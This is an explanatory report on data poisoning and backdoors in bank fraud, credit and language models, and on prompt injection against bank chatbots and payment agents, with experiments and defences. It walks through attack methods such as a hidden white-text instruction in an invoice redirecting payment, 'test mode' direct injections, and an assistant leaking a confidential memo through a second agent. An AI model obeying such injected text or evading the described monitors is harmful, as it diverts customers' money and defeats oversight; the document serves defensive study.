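Corrupted data and models can also come from suppliers. A bank may buy address or device data, start from a pretrained model or use an open-source code library, any of which may have been tampered with before the bank receives it. The U.S. Treasury warned that poisoning can happen at any stage of AI development and supply, and that data flows are hard to trace when products are sold through several intermediaries. FS-ISAC's *Combating Threats and Reducing Risks Posed by AI* (2024) lists open-source compromise and third-party data sources alongside data poisoning.

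Several banks can also train one model together without sharing customer records, a method called federated learning. Each bank trains on its own data and sends only the changes to the model's weights to a central server, which combines them. One dishonest or compromised bank can influence the model they all use.

An attacker can also contaminate the documents that a chatbot looks up when it answers, but this leaves the model's weights unchanged.

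### Lower accuracy, protected cases and backdoors

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) divides earlier poisoning attacks into availability, targeted and backdoor attacks, based on what the attacker wants. An availability attack lowers the model's performance in general, while a targeted attack makes it misjudge a small set of chosen cases.

Some of these aims are much easier to notice than others. Suppose an insurer's model screens 10,000 claims a month and gets 97% right. An availability attack that cuts this to 90% causes 700 more errors, and a test on correctly labelled claims would reveal it. If the attacker only wants 30 claims from one repair garage to pass, accuracy falls by at most 0.3 percentage points, which is easy to mistake for chance. A backdoor may not lower the test result at all. A thief therefore has good reason to target specific claims or plant a backdoor, while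 an availability attack suits someone who wants to damage the insurer.

### An alert limit that moves

Suppose a bank raises an alert when a payment exceeds three times the mean of a customer's last 100 payments. The mean is $100, so the limit is $300. A thief who controls the account makes payments of $290, and each one replaces an old $100 payment in the calculation.

| Payments of $290 so far | Mean of last 100 | Alert limit | Payment of $400 |
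|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100.00 | $300.00 | flagged |
| 10 | $119.00 | $357.00 | flagged |
| 17 | $132.30 | $396.90 | flagged |
| 18 | $134.20 | $402.60 | passes |
| 20 | $138.00 | $414.00 | passes |

None of the twenty payments raises an alert. The rule works as the bank designed it, but the thief has changed what it counts as normal.

A frozen reference sample solves this problem. The bank keeps 100 payments from before the attack and calculates a second limit from them. That limit stays at $300, so the $400 payment still raises an alert. The bank can also compare the two samples directly. If genuine payments have a standard deviation of $50, the mean of 100 of them has a standard error of 50/√100 = $5. After ten payments of $290, the current mean is $119, compared with $100 in the reference sample. The difference is 3.8 standard errors, which is already very unlikely to be chance.

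The bank could instead use the median, the middle value when it sorts the payments by size. The median stays at $100 until the thief has replaced half of the payments.

A customer who gets a pay rise or moves house causes the same shift as the thief, so the bank cannot use the comparison to tell poisoning from natural drift. The bank must also replace the reference sample eventually, and a patient thief can get payments into the new one. The bank can reduce this risk by adding only payments old enough that any dispute would already have arrived.

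### Experiments on fraud and insurance models

Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023), in *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, tested a similar attack on much more realistic systems. They took about 476,000 transfers, nearly all genuine transfers from an Italian bank, and trained six fraud detectors, which they retrained every one or two weeks. A simulated attacker controlled the accounts of thirty victims for two months. The attacker first imitated each victim's usual amounts and hours, and later raised the amounts. Any transfer that the detector didn't flag was added to the next training set as genuine.

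An attacker who knew nothing about the detector stole between €42,000 and €350,000 on average, depending on the detector and the strategy. The poisoned records made up 0.01% to 0.02% of all transactions, or roughly 55 to 113 transfers. The attacker stole the least against a random forest and a system that combined it with a second model, at most about €65,000 each. An attacker with full knowledge of the detector stole up to €1 million without raising an alert.

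These sums include what evasion alone would have earned, so they do not measure the effect of poisoning by itself. The attacker also had an older set of the bank's transfers to practise on, which the researchers admit is hard to obtain. The simulation protected a victim only when the detector flagged a transfer. In reality, some of the thirty victims would probably have checked their statements and complained, which would have stopped the thefts and corrected the labels.

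Random changes to labels do more visible damage. In *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models* (2025), a model caught 88% of fraudulent insurance claims before poisoning and 47% after, and its overall accuracy fell from 97.2% to 74.5%. Zeng and colleagues report that the attacker changed 5% of the labels. An insurer would notice a fall this large if it tested the model on labels it could trust. If the test labels came from the same corrupted records, the result would be harder to interpret.

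Attackers do more damage with each change if they choose the labels carefully. Zeng and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment by Gallagher and co-workers on models that forecast financial prices. The attacker swapped "buy" and "sell" on the 10% of training examples that made the worst trades, and the model's losses rose by more than 130%.

Poisoning can also build up over rounds of retraining. In a 2024 experiment in the same survey, an attacker added a few malicious records each round. The error rate was 0.21% after five rounds, 0.73% after ten and 30% after fifteen. The data were artificial and had only two fields, so the timing means little for a real bank. But a firm that compares each new model only with the previous one could miss the early rounds of such an attack.

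### Backdoors in credit and card models

Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, planted backdoors in neural networks trained on about 589,000 loan records and on several datasets from outside finance. Their least conspicuous trigger was a rare combination of three values, each common by itself. With at most 3% of the training records poisoned, the trigger produced the attacker's chosen answer almost every time in most tests. Accuracy on ordinary records hardly changed, although the loan models were right only about two-thirds of the time to begin with. In another version the attacker left every label correct, so checking labels would not have found the attack, and the backdoor still worked in over 90% of cases in most tests.

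In *CatBack*, Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025) poisoned 1% of a public card-fraud dataset and could then make the model give whichever answer they chose, "fraud" or "genuine", more than 99% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary payments stayed above 99.8%, but this is a weak test because 99.8% of the payments are genuine, so a model that approved everything would score about the same.

In both studies the attacker could edit training records freely. One percent of the card data is about 2,800 payments, and an outsider would have to make all of them with the right values in every field. An employee, a data seller or a company that trains the model for the bank could corrupt that many records much more easily.

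### Models trained by several banks

Most available figures on federated learning come from outside finance. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) studied a model that predicts the next word a person will type, with 80,000 participants. Making a backdoor work half the time took eight malicious participants if they tampered with the updates they sent, and 400 if they poisoned only their own data.

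*Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (2024) is more reassuring. The accuracy of spam and malware detectors hardly changed when up to 5% of participants poisoned their data. At 20%, accuracy fell by 9.7% for spam and 2.0% for malware. The two studies are compatible because this one measured general accuracy, which an effective backdoor does not change, while the other measured a backdoor.

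Neither threshold applies directly to banks. If ten banks train a model together, one compromised member is 10% of the participants. But ten banks under contract can vet one another, which 80,000 phone users cannot do.

The server can limit the damage by ignoring extreme updates. Suppose nine banks propose a value of 0.10 for some weight and the tenth proposes 5. The plain mean is 0.59. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest proposals first, is 0.10. Zeng and colleagues warn that a malicious participant can craft updates that get past such checks. The server cannot inspect the customer records behind an update, because the arrangement is designed to avoid sharing them. Some systems also use secure aggregation, which shows the server only the combined update. This protects customers' privacy better, but it prevents a detector from comparing individual updates.

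### How few documents can backdoor a language model

A language model first learns from a huge collection of text, much of it from the public web, where anyone can publish. In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities reported that the number of documents needed to poison a model was nearly constant across the model sizes they tested (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). Researchers had previously measured poisoning as a percentage of the training text, which suggested that larger models would be harder to attack. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training text, each containing a trigger phrase followed by random words. A successful backdoor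 would make the model write nonsense after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

With 250 documents, the backdoor worked in models of every size, but with 100 it did not work. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a trained model to a task. The backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. The fine-tuning result is probably more relevant to banks, because few of them train a language model from scratch but many could fine-tune one on old customer conversations. A bank can't rely on a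 large volume of clean conversations to prevent poisoned ones from affecting the model.

The backdoor in this study made models write nonsense, which is easy to teach and of little use to a thief. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a more complex behaviour, such as misusing a payment tool, would need more documents. They also did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a model into a helpful assistant. In a smaller experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The largest model was small compared with the leading commercial ones, so the number of documents needed may not stay constant at their scale.

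### Tracing and checking the records

*Machine Learning Security Against Data Poisoning* reviews defences that work on the training data and others that work on the finished model. Data provenance is the record of where each training example came from, who labelled it, who has changed it and which versions of the model used it. Provenance rarely exposes an attack by itself, because a thief's transfer comes from the bank's own payment system, which is a legitimate source. It becomes useful when something else has raised suspicion. For example, if investigators find that a merchant was fraudulent, they can look up every model trained on its payments and retrain those models without that data.

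Provenance also lets a firm compare sources. According to *AI Product Security* (2023), unusual records that keep coming from a small group of contributors may indicate an attack. The guide says this check may not distinguish poisoning from natural drift, but it can still give a firm a reason to investigate.

Searching the training data for outliers (records far from the rest) works better against careless attackers. In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) made the first systematic study of poisoning in linear regression, using loan data among others. They designed a defence that sets aside the records that fit the model worst. Paladini and colleagues argue that this would not stop their attack, because the thief's transfers closely resemble the victim's own. They also tried an anomaly detector designed to find poisoned records, but it brought no significant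 improvement.

To prepare the detector for attacks, the researchers copied random genuine transfers, changed details such as the receiving account and the IP address, and added the copies that fooled the detector to its training data, labelled as fraud. This stopped the attack completely in some tests, though one of the six detectors improved little and sometimes did worse. False positives rose by between 13% and 83%, depending on the model, so more honest customers would have had payments stopped.

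### The influence of single records

A firm can also ask how much a decision depends on each training record. The direct method is to remove the record, retrain and compare, but this is far too slow for a model with millions of records. For a model with smooth error functions, influence functions give an approximation. If a model has n training records, removing record z changes its error on a test case t by about

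(1/n) × ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where ∇L(z) and ∇L(t) show how the error on each record changes with the weights, and H describes how sharply the average training error curves around the chosen weights. If a few records turn out to have pushed a fraudulent payment's score down, an analyst can examine them.

This method can miss an attack if the bank tests records one at a time. In the alert limit example, removing one of the twenty $290 payments lowers the limit only from $414 to $409, so the $400 payment still passes. Removing three lowers the limit to just under $400, and the payment raises an alert. The bank therefore has to test groups of payments, and it needs good provenance records to know which ones belong together. Influence functions also require a suspicious decision to start from. They are less reliable for large neural networks, and tree-based models require a different method.

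### Clusters and spectral signatures

Poisoned records may look normal in every field and still produce unusual activations, the internal values a neural network calculates for each record. A backdoored network often has to respond distinctively to the trigger, and this response may be visible in its activations.

In activation clustering, the firm takes all training records with the same label, such as "repaid", and collects the model's activations for them from one of its last layers. A standard algorithm then uses these activations to divide the records into two groups. If one group is small and clearly separate, an analyst looks at what its records have in common. If they share an unusual combination of values, this suggests a trigger. But clean data also contain small, distinct groups, such as farmers or recent immigrants, and deleting their records would make the model worse for those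 customers.

Spectral signatures look for the direction in which the activations vary most. Write hᵢ for the activations of record i and h̄ for their mean. The firm subtracts the mean from every record's activations, stacks the results into a matrix, and finds its top right singular vector v, which points in the direction of greatest variation. Each record then gets the score

sᵢ = [(hᵢ − h̄) · v]².

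The firm removes the records with the highest scores and retrains.

Suppose a layer has only two neurons and the firm examines 100 records with the same label. Ninety are genuine, half with activations (1, 0) and half with (−1, 0). Ten are poisoned and have activations (0, 5). The mean activation is (0, 0.5). The variance is 0.9 for the first neuron and 2.25 for the second, so v points along the second. Each genuine record scores 0.5² = 0.25 and each poisoned record scores 4.5² = 20.25.

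If only three of the 100 records are poisoned, the variance of the second neuron falls to 0.73, while that of the first is 0.97, so v points along the first neuron. The genuine records now score 1 and the poisoned ones score 0, so the firm would delete genuine records and keep the poisoned ones. In this example the method works only if more than 4% of the records are poisoned, or if the poisoned records' activations lie further from the rest.

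Pleiter and colleagues found spectral signatures the most effective of the three defences they tried. The scores clearly separated poisoned from clean records in most cases. The separation mostly disappeared when they simulated an attacker who knew about the defence and chose trigger values that were already common among records with the target label. On the one dataset where it remained, some unpoisoned classes showed a similar pattern, so a firm could easily have suspected the wrong records. Tajalli and colleagues report that their attack evaded spectral signatures in over 78% of cases.

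### Checking a model without its training data

Clustering and spectral signatures are of little use when a supplier trains the model, because a dishonest supplier will not hand over the poisoned records. The bank can instead search the model for a trigger. Neural Cleanse, a well-known method for image classifiers, looks for the smallest change that makes the model assign inputs of every kind to a given class. If one class needs a much smaller change than the others, the model probably has a backdoor. Most fraud and default models have only two classes. Pleiter and colleagues note that the comparison fails in that case, and they point to a later method that handles it.

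For tabular data, a bank can also search for triggers by trying combinations of values one by one. With 60 numerical fields and ten test values for each, there are 600 possible triggers that use one field and about 34 million that use three. A fast model can score that many, but the number grows quickly with more fields or more test values per field. Some combinations will also change many decisions for legitimate reasons. A very high income might get almost anyone a loan.

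A firm can also try to remove a backdoor without finding it. Fine-pruning deletes the neurons that are least active on clean data, then briefly retrains the rest. On a dataset about forest cover, Pleiter and colleagues used it to cut a backdoor's success rate from 99.7% to 4.2%, while accuracy fell from 95.4% to 92.1%. They had to delete half the neurons in the layers they pruned. Because they had planted the backdoor themselves, they could see when it stopped working, but a bank would not know when to stop pruning.

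A signed model file lets a bank detect tampering that happens after the supplier signs it. The supplier calculates a short fingerprint of the file, or hash, and signs it with a secret key. Before loading the model, the bank recalculates the hash and checks the signature with the supplier's public key. Even one altered weight would change the hash. The same check works for code libraries. It gives a nearly certain answer with hardly any false alarms, which none of the statistical methods can do, but it can't detect earlier corruption, such as poisoned training data.

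### Backdoors that no test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model can contain a backdoor that no practical test can detect. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a loan model. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can change any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves it. The company could sell this service to applicants.

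One of their constructions works on any model and uses a digital signature, like those used to sign model files. The altered model checks whether tiny details of an application make up a valid signature. If they do, it gives the answer the company wants. Otherwise, it answers as the original model would. A bank that can only submit test applications would have to forge a signature to find an application that the two models treat differently. Even a bank that had seen some of the altered applications could not produce a new one.

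Another kind of backdoor stays hidden even from a bank that can inspect all the weights and the training data. The company runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the program uses. The bank could distinguish the resulting model from one trained without tampering only by solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible to solve. The proof covers two fairly simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and certain networks with a single hidden layer. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether it extends to other popular training methods.

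Neither good test results nor a full inspection can certify a model that a bank gets from a trainer it does not trust. The theorem applies only when the attacker controls the training itself, which a customer who disputes payments or repays small loans does not. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that spectral methods would probably make attacks that work only by poisoning data detectable. The theorem also covers only the model, so a bank may still find evidence in its loans. If the company sells approvals to people who cannot repay, the loans will default, and the bank may find that the borrowers share a broker or an address.

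The bank can also defend itself without finding the backdoor. It can train the model itself, or it can supply the random numbers for training and demand a mathematical proof that the company ran the agreed program. Producing that proof takes far more computing than the training alone, and the method works only if the bank is buying computing power and not expertise. The bank can also add random noise to each application before scoring it, but it has to know roughly how large the hidden changes are, and too much noise makes the model useless. Training the model a little further is not a safe remedy, because backdoors built from signatures can survive it.

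A result from October 2026 narrows the problem for attackers who can act only through labelled data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, starts from the fact that a training program which installs a trigger from labelled examples has also learned to recognise the trigger from them. Write S for the labelled examples, Train(S) for the resulting model, and B for a check of whether the backdoor fires on an input x. Then

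h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

is itself a trigger detector. A defender who has as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same program and get a detector that is about as accurate as the backdoor. A secret rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the attacker to install. In experiments on language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, such a rule left both sides at chance.

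Kaneko's proof does not contradict the earlier theorem, because it does not cover an attacker who tampers with the weights or with the random numbers used in training. It also concerns reconstructing a trigger, not detecting one. After an incident, a bank with enough examples of triggered applications could work out the general rule and block new variants, instead of blocking known cases one at a time. But someone would have to notice the strange approvals before the bank could collect those examples.

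## How are bank chatbots and AI agents attacked through text, and can a firm notice?

An attacker can carry out prompt injection by writing something the model will read, such as a chat message, an email or an invoice. Unlike data poisoning, this requires no access to the model's training. The attack may make a chatbot give a false answer or reveal confidential information, or make an AI agent pay the attacker.

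### Why a language model mixes up instructions and data

A well-written database program keeps commands apart from data. If a bank customer types a command into the surname field of a form, the program stores it as a surname. A language model has no such separation, because it computes its response from instructions and documents together. Developers often put markers around the documents to separate them from instructions, but Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Render Before Reading* that a language model has no fixed grammar to enforce them.

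The tendency to obey instructions comes from training. Developers first train a model to predict text, then train it further on written instructions paired with good responses. Zhang and colleagues attacked four open models before and after this further training. For one, Qwen3.5-9B, the attacks' success rate rose from 2.4% to 69.0%. When they presented the same text as an image, the rate rose only from 0% to 4.8%, probably because training rarely presents instructions as images.

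Developers can't train a model to ignore everything in a document, because users often want it to act on what a document says. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts requests by how much they leave to outside text. A request to change an address to a stated one leaves nothing open. "Pay the bill in this file" leaves the payee and the amount to the file, and "do everything on my to-do list" leaves even the choice of action to the list. On GPT-4o mini without any defence, a standard attack succeeded in 87.5% of to-do-list cases, compared with 64% and 43% for the two more specific kinds.

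### A hidden instruction in an invoice

Suppose a bank's accounts department uses an agent to process supplier invoices. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) describes similar agents, which extract data from PDF invoices, check it against purchase orders and execute payments. An employee asks the agent to prepare payment of a $6,200 invoice from a cleaning company. The bank's supplier file lists the company's account, which ends in 4410. An attacker has got into the cleaning company's mailbox and added an instruction to the invoice, in white text on a white background, to pay an account ending in 9932 instead.

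If the agent follows the line, four logs contain traces of the attack:

| Log | What it records | What could raise an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Document | The PDF and the text extracted from it | The extracted text contains a sentence that is invisible on the page |
| Prompt | The bank's instructions, the employee's request and the invoice text, joined together | A classifier finds an instruction in the invoice text |
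| Tool call | "Prepare payment" with $6,200 and the account ending in 9932 | The account number comes only from the invoice |
| Payment request | $6,200 from the bank to the account ending in 9932 | The account differs from the one in the supplier file |

The agent's logins and file access look normal because it uses its own valid permissions. The payment system contains only the last of the four records. To reconstruct the attack, the bank must keep the full prompt and link all four records with a shared identifier. Otherwise an investigator can't tell whether the agent followed an attacker's instructions or misread a number.

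Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *GreyZone*, tested a similar attack on a sample banking assistant published by Microsoft. Automated attack tools wrote a note on an invoice, and a simulated user asked the assistant to help pay it. In one run, the assistant chose the attacker as the payee, selected a payment method and asked the user to confirm. The confirmation step held, and no money moved in any of the 12 runs. But the simulated user never answered, so the test doesn't show whether a busy employee would have noticed the wrong name.

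### Direct injection, indirect injection and contaminated document stores

In direct injection, the attacker is the user. A customer might tell a bank's chatbot that it is now in test mode, or that a manager has already approved a refund. *FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents against 856 such attacks in 31 simulated financial workflows, including lending, insurance and payments. Each workflow had a database that the agent could change, so the researchers could check what the agent did as well as what it wrote.

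Attack success rates ranged from 6.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 50.0% for Qwen3-Max. Against Qwen3-Max, attacks on insurance workflows succeeded most often, at 65.2%. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because insurance leaves more room for exceptions and urgent cases, while credit decisions follow more explicit rules. Asking the model to play a role worked better than disguising the request in a code. Even against Claude Haiku 4.5, at least one of eight techniques succeeded on 26% of the weaknesses tested, so an average success rate understates the risk from a customer who keeps trying.

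In indirect injection, the user is honest and the attacker's text arrives in a document, an email or a web page, as in the invoice example. The agent then acts with that user's permissions, which often makes the attack more dangerous than direct injection. If a chatbot can reach only the current customer's account, that limits what the customer can steal by injecting text directly.

An attacker can also tamper with the documents a chatbot draws on. Many chatbots search a collection of policies, product terms or past cases, and the application adds the most relevant passages to the prompt. Someone who can edit a shared page or upload a file can plant a passage that can affect every later conversation that retrieves it. The passage may not contain an instruction. A false refund limit is enough to make the chatbot promise too much money, and a filter that looks for commands would miss it. In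 Zhou and colleagues' tests, attacks on the knowledge base of an office assistant called Clawith succeeded in 10 of 12 runs.

The Japanese Bankers Association lists contamination of retrieved data among the risks of AI agents. To detect this, a bank can record which passages went into each answer and who last changed them. For approved policies, it can also compare the stored text with a signed original. This comparison does not work for customer emails or supplier documents, which have no approved version.

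### Classifiers that screen inputs

An injection classifier is usually a small model that estimates the probability that a piece of text contains an attack. The firm can drop flagged text or send it to a person. This stops the attacks that the classifier recognises but doesn't limit the damage from those it misses.

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared fifteen classifiers on the text that an agent's tools return. To get harmless examples, he ran the correct tool calls for each task without any language model or attacker. He then inserted attacks, repeated the calls and labelled every output that changed as injected. The tasks came from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, and from τ-bench, which simulates customer service at a shop and an airline. Results for four of the classifiers show how much they varied:

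| Classifier | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Harmless AgentDojo tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 2.1% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 17.5% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 59.8% |

The detection figures use a threshold that flags 1% of harmless outputs. The last column uses each classifier's default threshold and counts a task as blocked if the classifier flags any output in that task.

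PIGuard caught 95.1% of attacks on another benchmark, BIPIA, because its developers had trained it on similar examples from that benchmark. But in one of the AgentDojo banking tasks, it gave the harmless message "Password updated." the highest possible attack score. Horizon-Labs did best on both sets of agent tasks, though neither was in its training data, apparently because that data included tool outputs with planted instructions. A bank therefore can't rely on a published score and has to test a classifier on its own agents' tool outputs.

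Even a low false positive rate adds up over a long task. If a classifier wrongly flags a share α of harmless outputs, and its errors are independent, a harmless task with n outputs gets at least one false alarm with probability

1 − (1 − α)ⁿ.

With α = 1% and ten outputs, this is 9.6%.

Long documents can also cause false alarms. In *LongPIBench* (2026), Prompt Guard 2 flagged between 41% and 95% of harmless texts in four tasks, including email summaries and code review, although it flagged almost none of the harmless tool outputs in Liu's test. Raising the threshold does not always help. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), about a third of the harmless texts that specialised classifiers blocked had attack scores above 0.9, so no useful threshold would let them through.

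Results on financial attacks are worse. Yang and colleagues tested three general safety models as detectors:

| Safety model | Attacks detected | Legitimate requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 4 | 61.1% | 29.9% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 37.4% | 43.9% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 22.1% | 12.2% |

LLaMA Guard 3 flagged legitimate requests more often than attacks, so a flagged request was less likely to be an attack than an unflagged one. In *FinHarness*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran Prompt Guard 2 on 311 steps from a smaller set of attacks in the same benchmark and got no alerts. They explain that the classifier had learned to recognise phrases typical of prompt injection, while these attacks used forged documents, false identities and invented approvals. Such attacks look like ordinary business requests, and detecting them requires checking facts outside the text.

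A large language model can act as the classifier instead. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on web pages, Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged about 4% to 5% of harmless pages, the lowest rate among the leading models. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injected instruction, the same model had recognised the attack when asked about it separately. A separate screening step can therefore catch attacks that the same model would follow while working on a task.

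### Output checks and planted markers

An output check examines what the model produces. A bank can search a chatbot's reply for account numbers that do not belong to the current customer, or compare the account in a payment request with the one in the supplier file. If the check runs before the bank sends the reply or payment, it also limits damage.

Zhou and colleagues used such a check to judge an attack on a coding agent. The attacker posed as a tester and asked for a secret key, first in plain text and later in other forms, such as byte values. The agent refused these requests, and a search of its ten replies for known secrets found nothing. But a search for the exact key would have missed it if the agent had given it as byte values, so a firm needs to search for common encodings too.

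A bank can make some leaks easier to recognise by planting a marker, such as a random string with no other use, in the chatbot's confidential instructions. If the string appears in a reply, the chatbot has revealed at least part of those instructions. A fictitious customer record works similarly, because no legitimate task should need it. False alarms are rare, but a marker only reveals attacks that involve it. In the invoice example, the attacker has no reason to ask for the instructions or the fictitious record, so neither marker would help.

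Known-answer detection tests a document before the agent acts on it. The firm gives a model the document and tells it to repeat a secret string. If the string is missing from the response, something in the document may have diverted the model. In *LongPIBench*, this test caught every attack in the four tasks but also flagged every harmless document. A trained version, DataSentinel, flagged between 54% and 100% of the harmless documents. The benchmark's defence tests used a small model from 2024, and a stronger one might repeat the string more reliably. But DataSentinel also missed many attacks in Zhang and colleagues' tests on newer models. With DataSentinel in place, 59% to 70% of attacks succeeded, compared with 71% to 88% without a defence.

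### Tracking untrusted text

A system can record where each value came from and restrict how the agent uses it, without judging whether a document looks malicious. The employee's request and the supplier file count as trusted, but the invoice does not. Any value derived even partly from an untrusted source is also untrusted. The bank sets a rule for each sensitive action, for example that a payment's destination must come from a trusted source.

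In the invoice example, the system refuses the payment however the hidden line is worded, because the account ending in 9932 comes from the invoice. Tracking therefore limits damage even when nobody has detected an attack, and the refusal gives the security team something to investigate.

The rules are hard to write. The $6,200 also comes from the invoice, so a rule that rejected every untrusted value would block all invoices. The bank could accept the amount if it matches a purchase order. Tracking is also hard once a language model has read an untrusted document, since anything it writes afterwards may depend on that document. One design, CaMeL, deals with this by keeping untrusted data away from the component that plans the agent's actions.

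Labels also have to follow a request from one agent to another. In one of Zhou and colleagues' tests, an AI office assistant refused to give an ordinary employee a confidential memo about a takeover bid. When the employee claimed to have a manager's approval, the assistant asked a second agent for the memo without saying who wanted it. The second agent supplied the bid ceiling and the deadline. If the employee's identity had been attached to the request, the second agent's software could have refused it.

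Ma and colleagues compared ten defences, including CaMeL and a second tracking system called ROPE. CaMeL protected best overall, but it reduced useful work the most on four of the five models. ROPE lowered the share of harmless tasks completed by at most seven percentage points. The classifiers PIGuard and ProtectAI cut useful work by a quarter to a half on every model. A bank that wants to limit damage may therefore lose less work with tracking than with a poor filter, although it has to build the tracking into the agent and maintain the rules.

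### Comparing tool calls with the request

A monitor can also compare each action the agent proposes with what the user asked for. A request to summarise an invoice, for example, should not lead to a payment. A simple version, called a tool filter, chooses the tools needed for the request and removes the rest before the agent reads any documents. In *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025), a tool filter cut successful attacks on simulated banking tasks to nearly zero. A detector did as well but substantially reduced the agent's useful work. The filter wouldn't stop the invoice attack because the agent needs the payment tool for its legitimate task, so the monitor also has to check the account number.

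*FinHarness* checks each call before it runs. It gives every step a risk score s based on the user's request and the proposed action, then adds up the scores of the last five steps. If

sₜ₋₄ + sₜ₋₃ + sₜ₋₂ + sₜ₋₁ + sₜ > 1,

the system asks a stronger language model to judge the step instead of a cheaper one. In one example, an attacker asked for approval of a 20-million-yuan invoice for vague consulting services. Each of the five steps scored only 0.22, and a cheap judge that looked at each step approved the payment. The total reached 0.88 after four steps and 1.10 after five, which triggered the stronger check. The system also passed its evidence to the agent, which then referred the case to a person.

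Jia and colleagues tested several arrangements on 107 attacks and 107 legitimate cases from Yang and colleagues' benchmark:

| Arrangement | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate cases approved |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance instructions only | 38.3% | 41.1% |
| *FinHarness*, stronger judge when risk adds up | 15.0% | 39.3% |
| *FinHarness*, stronger judge at every step | 8.4% | 37.4% |
| Adapted version of InferAct, another monitor | 0.9% | 8.4% |

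InferAct blocked nearly all attacks but also nearly all legitimate work. *FinHarness* blocked little legitimate work, but the agent approved only 41% of legitimate cases even without it, so the agent was far from ready for a bank. With 107 cases of each kind, a difference of two or three percentage points could easily be chance.

A monitor limits damage only if it checks each call before the call runs. With one of the other judges in the comparison, 17.8% of attacks succeeded when it checked calls in advance, and 38.3% succeeded when it checked them afterwards, the same rate as with no judge. A late check can't reverse a payment, but it still leaves a record for investigators.

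### How often attacks succeed on recent models

Newer models resist simple attacks much better, but the results depend heavily on how hard the attacker tries. Zhang and colleagues first used seven fixed attack texts on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.7 never followed them, and GPT-5.5 did so in 0.8% of cases. They then collected attacks from two automated methods and from seven human experts, who spent 144 hours on the banking tasks. They tried every attack on every model and counted a case as compromised if any attack worked. The share of banking cases compromised was 14.3% for Claude Opus 4.7, 19.0% for GPT-5.5, 83.3% for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini and 97.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

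Claude Haiku 4.5 was also the most robust model in Yang and colleagues' finance benchmark, where attacks on it succeeded 6.7% of the time. A bank that chose it because of that result would still know little about how well it resists determined attackers who plant text in documents.

Public competitions give lower figures because they usually count every attempt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a contest where 464 people made about 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across models. Robustness depended more on a model's family and training than on its general ability, so a bank can't assume a more capable model is safer.

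Developers have since reported further progress. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's tests in August 2026. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, and that attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts in a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan. These tests were not specific to banking, and the companies measured different things. VentureBeat's comparison in spring 2026 found that Google had published no prompt-injection measurements for its Gemini 3 models, so a bank could not compare all the main suppliers even roughly.

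Zhang and colleagues also tried converting all untrusted text into images before the model read it. This prevents some attacks but doesn't detect them. In the banking tests, it cut the attack success rate from 97.6% to 9.5% against Claude Haiku 4.5, but only from 14.3% to 11.9% against Claude Opus 4.7. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite remained almost completely exposed. Across all AgentDojo tasks, the change in useful work completed under attack ranged from a loss of 14 percentage points to a gain of 10. With invoices, the model may also misread a digit in an account number, and a scanned invoice is already an image, so converting it adds no protection.

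### Permissions and human approval

Attackers who adapt to a defence have beaten many published defences, including filters that blocked every standard attack in Ma and colleagues' tests. The usual response is to limit what a deceived agent can do. Suppose the bank lets its invoice agent pay only accounts already in the supplier file, and no more than $10,000 a day in total. If the payment system enforces both limits, even an agent that obeys every hidden instruction can't send money to the account ending in 9932. It could still overpay a real supplier by up to $10,000 a day. The account limit works only if the agent can't edit the supplier file. Otherwise, an attacker could make it add the new account first.

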